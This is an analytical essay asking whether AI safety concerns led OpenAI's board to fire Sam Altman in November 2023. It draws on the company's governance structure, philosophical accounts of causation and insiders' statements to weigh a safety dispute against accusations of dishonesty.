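# Did Disagreement over AI Safety Cause OpenAI's Board to Fire Sam Altman in 2023?

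## What happened in November 2023 and what is in dispute

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board of directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders. The only reason it gave was that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of the company's employees then threatened to leave. By the following Tuesday night, Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

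The directors did not say that week what Altman had been less than candid about. Many observers attributed the firing to concerns about AI safety. They thought the directors fired Altman because he was moving too fast with a dangerous technology. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, ranging from unsafe releases to the loss of human control over very capable systems. People still disagree about whether safety concerns led to the firing, partly because they interpret the claim differently.

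### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter defines it in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

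OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff to build such systems, so it set up a "capped-profit" company that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the charter came before their financial stake, even if they lost all of it. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

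OpenAI's directors therefore had a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest) to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, unlike directors of an ordinary company, who have to look after its shareholders' interests. Six months before he was fired, Altman told senators in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that each director had to advance the mission, which he described as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial", and that the main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed a later restructuring, adds that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the duty.

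The board also had the power to act on it. It governed all of OpenAI's activities and could appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws also let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Shareholders can normally vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors had no vote, as Fortune (2023) pointed out in the week of the firing. Those investors included Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion.

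This structure makes the safety explanation plausible, because a director who thought a product launch reckless would have had good grounds to oppose it, even at the expense of revenue. But the structure fits a dispute about honesty equally well. Half of the directors in November 2023 did not work at OpenAI, and they could hardly supervise the company for humanity's benefit if the chief executive gave them bad information.

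(OpenAI has since changed its form. Under the arrangement of October 2025, which OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation, and investors hold ordinary shares.)

### The people involved

The board had six members in November 2023:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a co-founder who had previously run the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He held no equity in OpenAI.
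- Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was OpenAI's president and chaired the board.
- Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder, was the chief scientist.
- Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website.
- Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
- Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

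Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were the four directors who voted to remove Altman. The last three were independent, meaning they did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it.

Four votes were enough only because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. The investor Reid Hoffman, the Neuralink executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had all stepped down earlier in 2023 (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*). With nine members, a majority would have required five votes.

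Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not on the board. She had been part of OpenAI's leadership for five years and ran its research, product and safety functions.

### The five days

According to Brockman, who was not present, Altman joined a video meeting at noon on Friday 17 November at Sutskever's request and learned that the board was firing him. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but meant to keep him on staff; he resigned a few hours later. OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work. The announcement contained no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

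Murati held the post for about two days. Altman went to the company's headquarters on Sunday while investors and staff pressed for his reinstatement, but the directors refused. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day the number had reached 747 out of 770, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which relied on people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Associated Press obtained a copy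 but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever, who had already publicly apologised for his part in the firing, also signed.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Taylor confirmed these terms to staff the following week in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Murati went back to her old job, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Brockman returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman was on the new board. Taylor and Summers later chose the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

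The size of the revolt explains why the firing failed, but it is very little evidence of why the directors fired Altman, because they had still not given specific reasons.

### Two accounts of the firing

The popular version of the safety claim is that cautious directors stopped a chief executive who was racing to commercialise AI. Within a day of the firing, on 18 November, Lichtenberg and Ivanova described a "leading early theory" that traced it to the strain between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its new commercial power. They connected this strain to a wider quarrel in the industry between "accelerationists", who want the economic gains from AI as soon as possible, and "doomers", who fear that AI could turn on its makers and threaten humanity's existence. They also cited an anonymous source who had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over how fast to develop AI, how to commercialise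 products and how to reduce potential harms.

Other outlets gave similar accounts, some more cautiously than others. The Economist called the directors' reasons "murky" but thought they might involve a push for new products with too little concern for safety. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, contrasted Altman, the face of AI's rapid commercialisation, with board members who had expressed serious concerns about its risks. Some commentators pointed to directors' ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Some of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. A later report suggested that a worrying technical advance in a research project called Q* had played a part.

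Recent events at OpenAI made a clash over safety plausible, but they do not show that such a clash led to the board's vote. ChatGPT had become a worldwide success in a matter of months, Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in January, and Altman had spent the week of his firing promoting the technology at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

The rival account is that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. This is closest to the reason the board gave in public. It also fits what the company told its employees that weekend. According to another article in Fortune (2023), the company said the firing did not arise from malfeasance or from financial, business or safety matters.

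Much of the sworn evidence for this account came later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now runs a competing AI company. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

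However, she also said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). So at least one senior colleague found Altman deceptive at times but did not want him gone. Gold and Delouya reported in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026) that when Musk's lawyer put the accusations of dishonesty to him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations.

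### Three things the claim can mean

The two accounts are closer than they look. Directors who stop trusting a chief executive usually believe he has told a falsehood, and at OpenAI that falsehood could have been about safety. Directors who believe their company may build a dangerous technology may also be less willing to tolerate falsehoods of any kind. The claim that Altman lost his job over AI safety can therefore be read in at least three ways.

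The most familiar explanation is that the directors fired Altman over a *safety dispute*, meaning that they disagreed with him about how fast or how carefully to develop or release AI. This explanation does not require Altman to have misled anyone.

The claim can also refer to *safety-related dishonesty*, meaning that the directors fired Altman for dishonesty and some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews. One such allegation concerns the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed risky models and features before release. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. A director could object to such a falsehood without having a view on whether the model was safe or how quickly OpenAI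 should move.

The final possibility is *safety as the stakes*, in which the directors fired Altman for dishonesty that they judged intolerable because of how dangerous the technology might become. The falsehoods could be about anything, including money or office politics. Sutskever came close to this position when he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The word "any" leaves some doubt, though, because it suggests that he might have objected just as strongly at a company with a different goal.

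Whether safety caused the firing depends on which of these is meant. A director could truthfully say both that the board did not disagree with Altman about the speed of OpenAI's work and that it would have been more patient with him if the company had sold office software.

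## What it would mean for safety concerns to have caused the decision

The word "caused" is as ambiguous as "safety". The claim that safety concerns caused the firing could mean that Altman would have kept his job without them, or only that they helped turn some of the directors against him. There might be good evidence for the weaker claim and very little for the stronger one. The cause is also harder to identify because the four directors could have voted to fire Altman for different reasons.

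### Necessary causes and contributing causes

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. The philosopher David Lewis (1973) built a theory around this idea in *Causation*, arguing that if one event would not have occurred without another, the second is one of the first's causes. To test whether something was a cause, we imagine a world without it that is otherwise as close as possible to what really happened. For the firing, we would keep the same directors, chief executive and week, and remove only the safety concerns.

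Each version of the safety claim is tested by imagining a different change to the facts. To test for a safety dispute, we imagine directors who agreed with Altman about the speed of OpenAI's work but had the same complaints about his honesty. To test for safety-related dishonesty, we remove the alleged falsehoods about safety reviews and keep the others. Safety as the stakes is much harder to test, because we have to keep all the alleged falsehoods and imagine that the technology was harmless. A company with a harmless product would probably not have had a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity, so it is difficult to say what the same directors would have done.

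We also have to decide what counts as the same outcome. Lewis pointed out that "the death of Socrates" can mean the death Socrates died or any death he might have died instead. Similarly, directors with no safety concerns might have kept Altman in November 2023 and fired him the following spring over something else. The most useful question is whether, without those concerns, they would still have fired him at about the time they did.

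Lewis did not think that every cause was a but-for cause. Suppose the directors fired Altman over a false statement about a safety review, but a financial complaint due to reach them the next day would have led them to fire him anyway. The false statement would still have caused the firing. Lewis called this preemption, and dealt with it by tracing the chain of events from the actual cause to the effect. Doubts about his treatment of such cases later led him to revise the theory fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. He set aside cases where two factors are each enough and have an equal claim to be the cause, because he had no firm opinion about them. A director's vote against Altman would be such a case if the director had two sufficient reasons for it.

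*Causes and Conditions* (J. L. Mackie, 1965) gives an account that suits contributing causes better. In its example, experts trace a house fire to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because someone could have knocked over a lit oil stove instead. It was not sufficient, because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and without the short circuit the other two would not have been. Mackie called such a factor an "inus condition", short for "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

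An allegation about a safety review could have helped cause Altman's firing even if it wasn't enough on its own. It might have been enough in combination with other complaints and a board that had shrunk to six members.

Mackie thought that experts who blame a fire on a short circuit usually also mean that nothing else present would have been enough to start it. That requirement is too strict for what we ordinarily call a contributing cause. If a safety allegation helped to persuade a director, it contributed to the vote, even if the director's other complaints would have been enough without it.

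Another of Mackie's examples shows how dishonesty could have been necessary for the firing even if no particular falsehood was. A cricket team's wicket-keeper (similar to a baseball catcher) is also a good batsman. He is injured and cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either the missing batsman or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, so neither was necessary, but the injury was necessary because it caused both. Similarly, directors might have been willing to fire Altman over falsehoods about safety reviews alone, or over falsehoods about other matters alone. His dishonesty, as they saw it, would then be a but-for cause of the firing, though its connection with safety would not be.

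None of this identifies *the* cause. Lewis observed that people single out one cause from many because it is unusual, because someone could have controlled it, because they think it good or bad, or because they want to talk about it. He did not say how they should choose. So when a commentator writes that safety was the "real" reason for the firing, the word "real" mostly adds emphasis.

Safety was also a cause in an obvious but uninteresting sense. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, describes a nonprofit that wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". Without that aim, there might have been no nonprofit board and nobody with both the power and the inclination to remove Altman. But this would be just as true if the directors had fired him for falsifying his expenses. The claim that safety caused the firing is therefore only worth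 debating if it is about the directors' reasons.

### The reasons a director acted on

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is the classic account of how reasons relate to actions. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that, for Davidson, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. A director who wanted OpenAI to release its models more slowly, and believed that removing Altman would achieve this, had a reason to vote for his removal.

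However, the director might have voted for removal for a different reason. Davidson wrote that a person can have a reason to do something and then do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". He argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* describes having many reasons for an act when only one of them is the reason for doing it. That is probably too simple for a boardroom, where a director may well act on several reasons at once, but it is still important to separate the reasons that moved the director from those that did not.

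A director's general opinions about AI are therefore limited evidence of why that director voted to fire Altman. Having written about the dangers of AI, or belonged to a movement that worried about them, would give a director a possible reason to oppose Altman, but would not show that the director acted on it. The same director presumably held similar opinions during the months or years when the board kept Altman in place. To connect those opinions with the vote, we would need messages or notes written at the time, or the director's own account, that showed what had changed.

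The effects of the firing are not a reliable guide to its purpose either. In one of Davidson's examples, a man turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Removing Altman might have slowed OpenAI's product launches, but this does not mean the directors removed him to slow them.

Even a causal link between a worry and an action may not be enough. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish causes the other man to fall, but he never chooses to drop him. Similarly, a director who worried about AI might have watched Altman more closely as a result, caught him in what looked like a lie about money, and voted to fire him purely because of the lie. The worry would then have contributed to the firing without being a reason for it.

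The directors are the best witnesses to their own reasons. Davidson thought that people usually know why they acted without having to look for evidence, but he accepted that they can sometimes be wrong. People can also be untruthful about their reasons, especially when their reputations are at stake or a court case is under way. What the directors wrote before the vote is a valuable check on what they said afterwards, because they did not yet have a failed decision to defend.

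### Four voters and their grounds

Finding each director's reasons may still not tell us why "the board" fired Altman. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) discusses a case in which three judges decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the original court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. A majority therefore votes for a retrial, even though two of the three judges reject the claim about the evidence and two reject the claim about the confession.

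Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. The directors in this table are invented, and each thinks any one of the grounds would be enough to fire the chief executive.

| Director | He is moving too fast | He lied about safety reviews | He lied about other matters | Vote to remove him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
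| D | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Total who agree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All four directors vote to remove him, but no ground has the support of more than two. Three of them could honestly say that the speed of the company's work had nothing to do with their votes. Yet if D had been happy with that speed, D would have voted the other way, and the motion would have had only three votes. Likewise, A would have voted the other way without the lies about safety reviews, and B without the lies about other matters. Only C would have voted the same way if any one of the grounds had been absent. So if the motion needs four votes, each ground is a but-for cause of the firing, although none of them is the board's reason.

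Pettit noted that members of a group often agree on what to do for reasons that only partly overlap. But he also argued that a group can have reasons as a group, if its members collectively hold themselves to judgments they have made together. His examples include groups that have to justify their actions by reference to a charter, as OpenAI's board did. The board's public statement that Altman had not been consistently candid was the closest thing it had to a collective reason. A, B and C could have signed such a statement sincerely, but D could not. If all four real directors endorsed it in good faith, then each of them believed that Altman had been less than honest, though perhaps about different things.

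### How the votes add up

The table assumes that the motion needs all four votes. OpenAI's bylaws as of January 2016, included in its registration form, make this assumption reasonable but not certain.

Under those bylaws, a board meeting is valid if a majority of the directors in office attend, and a majority of those present can make a decision. If all six directors attend, a decision needs at least four votes. Every director must receive notice of a meeting, at least 48 hours ahead if it is given by phone or electronically. The board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director consents in writing, which would have given Altman a veto over his own dismissal.

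Four directors could have got around this veto. The directors were also the nonprofit's "members", a role a little like that of shareholders, and members could remove directors in writing, without notice or a meeting, if enough of them signed to win a vote with everyone present. On a board of six, that meant four signatures. The power to dismiss officers such as the chief executive belonged to the board. The four could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the only directors left, dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. Both steps would have needed all four directors.

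Three votes could have been enough only at a properly called meeting that at least one director missed. With five directors present, three are a majority, so even if one of the four had stayed away, the other three could have outvoted Altman and Brockman.

The rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws allow no more than seven directors, and OpenAI had nine in early 2023, so it had presumably amended them at least once. But The Economist's description of the bylaws in the week of the firing is consistent with the 2016 rules on removing directors.

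Altman and Brockman would almost certainly have opposed the motion, since Altman was its target and Brockman resigned within hours of it. If four votes were necessary, all four of the other directors had to support it, so any factor necessary to one director's vote was necessary to the firing. This makes the safety claim easier to establish, because it only has to be true of one director, but it helps rival explanations equally. If one director would have voted to keep Altman had it not been for a personal grievance, that grievance was also necessary to the firing.

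Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each of the four directors had a 90% chance of voting the same way without any safety concern. If these chances were independent of one another, the chance that all four would still have voted to fire Altman is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66%. There would be roughly a one in three chance that Altman would have kept his job, even though every director was individually very likely to vote against him. For the overall chance to reach 90%, each director's chance would have to be about 97%. Alternatively, if the directors had had a fifth potential supporter with the same 90% chance and still needed only four votes, the overall chance would have been about 92%.

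But the directors' votes were probably not independent, since they could talk to one another and look at the same evidence. In the extreme case, either all of them would have voted to fire Altman or none would, and the chance of the same outcome would be 90%. The true chance would probably be between 66% and 90%. One director could also have influenced all the others. If a single director's worries about safety had prompted the whole effort to remove Altman, there might have been no vote without those worries.

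Even if one director sincerely says they would have voted the same way without safety concerns, that is not enough to rule out those concerns as a but-for cause. We would need to show that all four directors who voted to fire Altman would have done so anyway.

### How courts deal with mixed motives

Courts often have to decide whether an employer fired someone for a particular reason when it had several. A well-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, had got into an altercation with another teacher, argued with cafeteria staff, sworn about students and made an obscene gesture to two girls. He had also told a local radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board decided not to renew his contract. When he asked why, the superintendent cited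 his lack of tact, mentioning both the radio station and the obscene gestures.

The trial court held that the First Amendment protected Doyle's call to the radio station. It ordered the school board to reinstate him with back pay because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It agreed that Doyle had met his burden of showing that his protected speech was a motivating factor, but held that the trial court should then have let the school board try to show that it would probably have made the same decision without the call. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the "same-decision defense". An appeals court eventually upheld a judgment in the school board's favour.

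One motive can also be decisive in a mixed-motive case. In a later labour dispute, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a finding that an employer would not have fired a worker without considering his protected activities.

*Mt. Healthy* is only an analogy here, but the order of its questions is useful. We should first ask whether safety was among the directors' motives. If it was, it was a contributing cause, and only then does it make sense to ask whether they would have fired Altman without it. The case did not govern OpenAI's board, which was not a public employer and could remove an officer "with or without cause" under the 2016 bylaws. Nor was safety an improper motive for directors whose mission was to make AI benefit humanity. The Supreme Court also put the burden of proof on the school board once Doyle had shown that his speech was a motive, and there is no similar reason to make either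 side of the OpenAI argument prove its case.

### What would confirm or refute each reading

The best evidence for a safety dispute would be a message or record from before the vote in which one of the four directors objected to the speed of OpenAI's work, or to a particular release, and gave this as a reason to remove Altman. It would also be strong evidence if a director later admitted that Altman could have kept his job by promising to slow down. The explanation would be doubtful if all four directors denied under oath that pace had influenced them and their private messages from the time supported their denials. A search for a successor who would release products just as quickly would also count against it. General statements about the dangers of AI would not settle the question.

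*Safety-related dishonesty* helped cause the decision only if at least one director believed before the vote that Altman had said something false about a safety review, and this belief influenced that director's vote. A mistaken belief could have influenced the vote as much as a correct one, though whether the statement was false matters to whether the directors treated Altman fairly. Evidence that the directors first heard the allegation after 17 November, or that they knew of it and thought it trivial, would count heavily against this explanation. If they took it seriously but all had other complaints that would have been enough for them to fire him, their belief would still be a contributing cause, though not a but-for cause.

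Decisive evidence about *safety as the stakes* is harder to find. The most persuasive evidence for it would be a record from before the vote of a director saying that the same conduct might be tolerable at an ordinary company but not at one trying to build AGI. A director's statement that any chief executive should lose their job for such conduct would be evidence against it. Statements made after the firing deserve some caution, because a director whose decision nearly destroyed a company has an obvious incentive to justify it as protecting humanity's future.

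People who deny that the firing was about safety usually mean that a dispute about safety did not cause it. Safety concerns could still have led to the firing without such a dispute, just as a charity could fire its treasurer for lying about an audit without disagreeing with him about accounting. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. That could be true even if the directors believed that Altman had lied about safety reviews, or thought his lies intolerable because of what OpenAI was trying to build.

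## What insiders said during the five days

The four directors explained the firing twice in writing between 17 and 22 November 2023. They did not mention a disagreement about AI safety either time, even to deny one. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Emmett Shear, its second interim chief executive, did deny one. They were more explicit than the directors, but they had no vote in the decision and knew less about it.

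### The announcement and the staff meeting

The directors had time to choose their words. All four signed a document ending Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). In the announcement, which came out on Friday, they accused Altman of a lack of candour and wrote that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

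In the announcement on OpenAI's website, the board also wrote that OpenAI was "deliberately structured to advance our mission" and that it needed new leadership. Like OpenAI's nonprofit structure, this statement fits a dispute about honesty and a dispute about safety equally well, though someone who already suspected a safety dispute could take it as a hint that Altman had put profit ahead of caution.

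The board's choice of successor is weak evidence against a safety dispute. The directors appointed Mira Murati and said they expected a "seamless transition". If they had wanted OpenAI to release products more slowly, it would have been odd to promise continuity under the executive in charge of those products. However, Murati was also in charge of safety, and the board was already looking for a permanent CEO.

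That afternoon, Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting. He rejected employees' suggestion that the board had carried out a "hostile takeover" and said that removing Altman was necessary to protect OpenAI's mission of making AI beneficial to humanity. Gruber (2023) quotes this account from a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, whose source was a person briefed on the remarks. The account is a paraphrase of a paraphrase, so we should not put much weight on individual words.

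Sutskever knew why he had voted to fire Altman, but he also had to win over a sceptical room, and appealing to the mission was an obvious way to do that. He was answering a question about whether the board had acted legitimately, not why it had acted. It is unclear from the reported remarks whether he thought Altman threatened the mission by being reckless or by being dishonest.

### Lightcap's memo

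On Saturday, Lightcap told employees in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The full text is in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023).

This was the broadest denial of the week. Taken literally, it rules out both a dispute over safety, such as how fast to release AI, and dishonesty about safety. If the directors had fired Altman partly because they thought he had lied about a safety review, their decision would have been related to OpenAI's safety practices. So if Lightcap was right, safety could have played a part only as the stakes.

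But Lightcap was not on the board, and he wrote in the same memo that the announcement "took us all by surprise". He and his colleagues had spoken to the directors several times to understand their reasons, and those conversations were still going on that morning, so it is strange that he spoke "definitively" about those reasons. We do not know exactly what the directors told him, but perhaps they assured him that there was no hidden scandal and he turned this into a list.

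He also had employees, customers and investors to reassure. Problems of the kind he listed might make a customer cancel a contract or a regulator open an inquiry, so the memo is probably best read as a promise that none were about to come out. He was also kinder to Altman than the board had been, since he described a breakdown in communication, which can be nobody's fault, while the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson later said the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman to return and for the board to resign.

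Lightcap's memo is therefore reasonable evidence that the executives knew of no safety scandal behind the firing, but much weaker evidence about what the four directors had discussed among themselves.

### The board's second statement

On Sunday night, the directors sent staff a memo that introduced Shear as the new interim chief executive. All four of them signed it.

In the memo, the directors expanded slightly on Friday's explanation. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" in dealing with them had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required. They said he had lost their trust and that removing him was the only way to "advance and defend" OpenAI's mission. They still did not describe a specific incident, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out of* (2023).

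They wrote that it was "paramount that any CEO be honest and transparent with his or her board". The word "any" suggests that they would have expected the same from the head of an office software company. But they also referred to what the board "was mandated to do", and OpenAI's board had a very unusual mandate. They might have thought that every chief executive should be honest and still have been quicker to fire one who was trying to build AGI.

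The four signatures on this memo make it the best evidence from that week of a reason the directors shared, but one signatory, Sutskever, changed sides the next day. Murati would not endorse the directors' position. She texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on something, and Field thinks she meant the memo.

Business Insider reported at the time that employees who wanted specifics about the firing got just two examples, relayed by Sutskever. Altman was said to have given the same project to two people, and to have given two board members different opinions of the same employee. Neither example has any obvious connection with AI safety. Employees were reportedly unconvinced, which is understandable, since many managers have done both without being fired.

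Both examples are about Altman telling people different things, as the directors alleged, and not about the speed of OpenAI's work. If they were the directors' whole case, any version of the safety claim would be hard to defend. But the examples shared with 770 employees may not be the ones that persuaded the board, because the directors might have held back anything that would identify an informant or reveal details of an unreleased product.

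### Shear's denial

In a post on X at about 1 a.m. on Monday, Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days and criticised how the board had handled the firing. In a second postscript, Shear (2023) wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

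He had played no part in the decision. The board had approached him that day, and he had accepted after a few hours' thought. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning first, so his denial was only as reliable as what the directors had told him. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reports that he threatened to quit if the board would not tell him why it had fired Altman, and infers that he had accepted the job without knowing any of the reasons. That is hard to reconcile with his post. More likely, the directors had given him a general account of their reasons and he wanted details or evidence.

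Shear had good reasons to play down safety. He needed to keep Microsoft, the customers and a workforce that was about to revolt. He was also known to worry about AI, and had said on a podcast that summer that the chance of an AI catastrophe was between 5% and 50%. Anyone who thought the board wanted to slow OpenAI down could easily have believed it had hired him to do so. But an outright lie would have been risky, because the directors could have contradicted him and he had just promised an investigation.

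Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about the dangers of AI, soon debated the wording of Shear's denial. Some thought the word "specific" was revealing. They argued that Shear would have denied as much as he truthfully could, because a broader denial would have served him better. Since he didn't simply write that the firing had nothing to do with safety, they concluded that this was probably false. The board might, for example, have had a general disagreement with Altman about safety that did not concern any particular product.

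This argument has some merit, because Lightcap had made a much broader denial two days earlier and Shear could have repeated it. But Shear also wrote that the board's reasoning was "completely different", and a general disagreement about safety is not completely different from a specific one. Anyone who takes "specific" literally should take that phrase literally too. Shear also probably didn't weigh every word. He was writing in the middle of the night, in a postscript that called OpenAI's models "awesome", and people often say "any specific" when they mean "any".

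If Shear was right, the directors did not fire Altman over any safety dispute, general or specific. But even the words "completely different" do not rule out the other two versions of the safety claim, because both are about dishonesty rather than disagreement.

Other commenters on the forum suggested that the directors had misled Shear, or that they had different motives from one another. The second possibility is a more serious problem for his denial, because he could have accurately passed on what one or two directors told him without knowing the others' motives.

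Shear went further in a later interview, saying he did not think Altman and the board differed significantly on how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it was, and that he thought the firing had nothing to do with such differences. Helen Toner, who had a vote on the firing, supported part of this account soon after she left the board, writing on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work", as Fortune (2023) reported.

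The board's support for commercialisation is also evidence against a safety dispute. But Shear is the only source for it, and he did not say how quickly the directors wanted to commercialise.

On Tuesday night, after the deal for Altman's return, Shear posted that this was the path that "maximized safety", according to another Fortune article (2023). He probably would not have written this if the directors had convinced him that Altman was reckless. However, the main alternative by then was for Altman and most of the staff to move to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no control over them, so even someone who thought Altman was reckless might have preferred that he return to OpenAI.

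### Remarks made in private

In their letter on Monday, employees complained that the board had told OpenAI's executives at a meeting that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The remark became notorious, but the employees did not say which director had made it.

In October 2025, when lawyers questioned him under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. He recalled that she was replying to executives, who had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He thought her wording had been even more direct.

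Toner has not disowned the remark, but she told the Wall Street Journal that she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, according to The Decoder. *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama*, which draws on the same interview, reports that the lawyer had warned the directors that they could be breaching their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, and claimed that it would be illegal for them not to resign immediately. Toner answered that the nonprofit's mission came first, and that its success did not by definition depend on the for-profit company. These accounts are compatible, since the lawyer could have been one of the executives or have been with them.

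Her position has some support in OpenAI's charter, which says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. An OpenAI director could therefore at least argue that the company's destruction might be a success, which a director of an ordinary company could hardly do.

The remark is good evidence that Toner put the mission ahead of the company's survival, but not of why she had voted to fire Altman. She made it after the vote, in reply to a threat, and a director who had fired him purely for lying could have said the same thing. She also did not say that she wanted the company to collapse, and she told the Wall Street Journal that the aim of the firing had been to strengthen OpenAI.

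The other directors did not necessarily agree with Toner either. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. He had voted with Toner to fire Altman two or three days earlier, so supporting the firing did not require sharing her view.

A text message from Murati to Altman is more relevant to the directors' motives. The two exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and Field quotes several of them. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, Murati replied that it would make no difference. She said the directors did not care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

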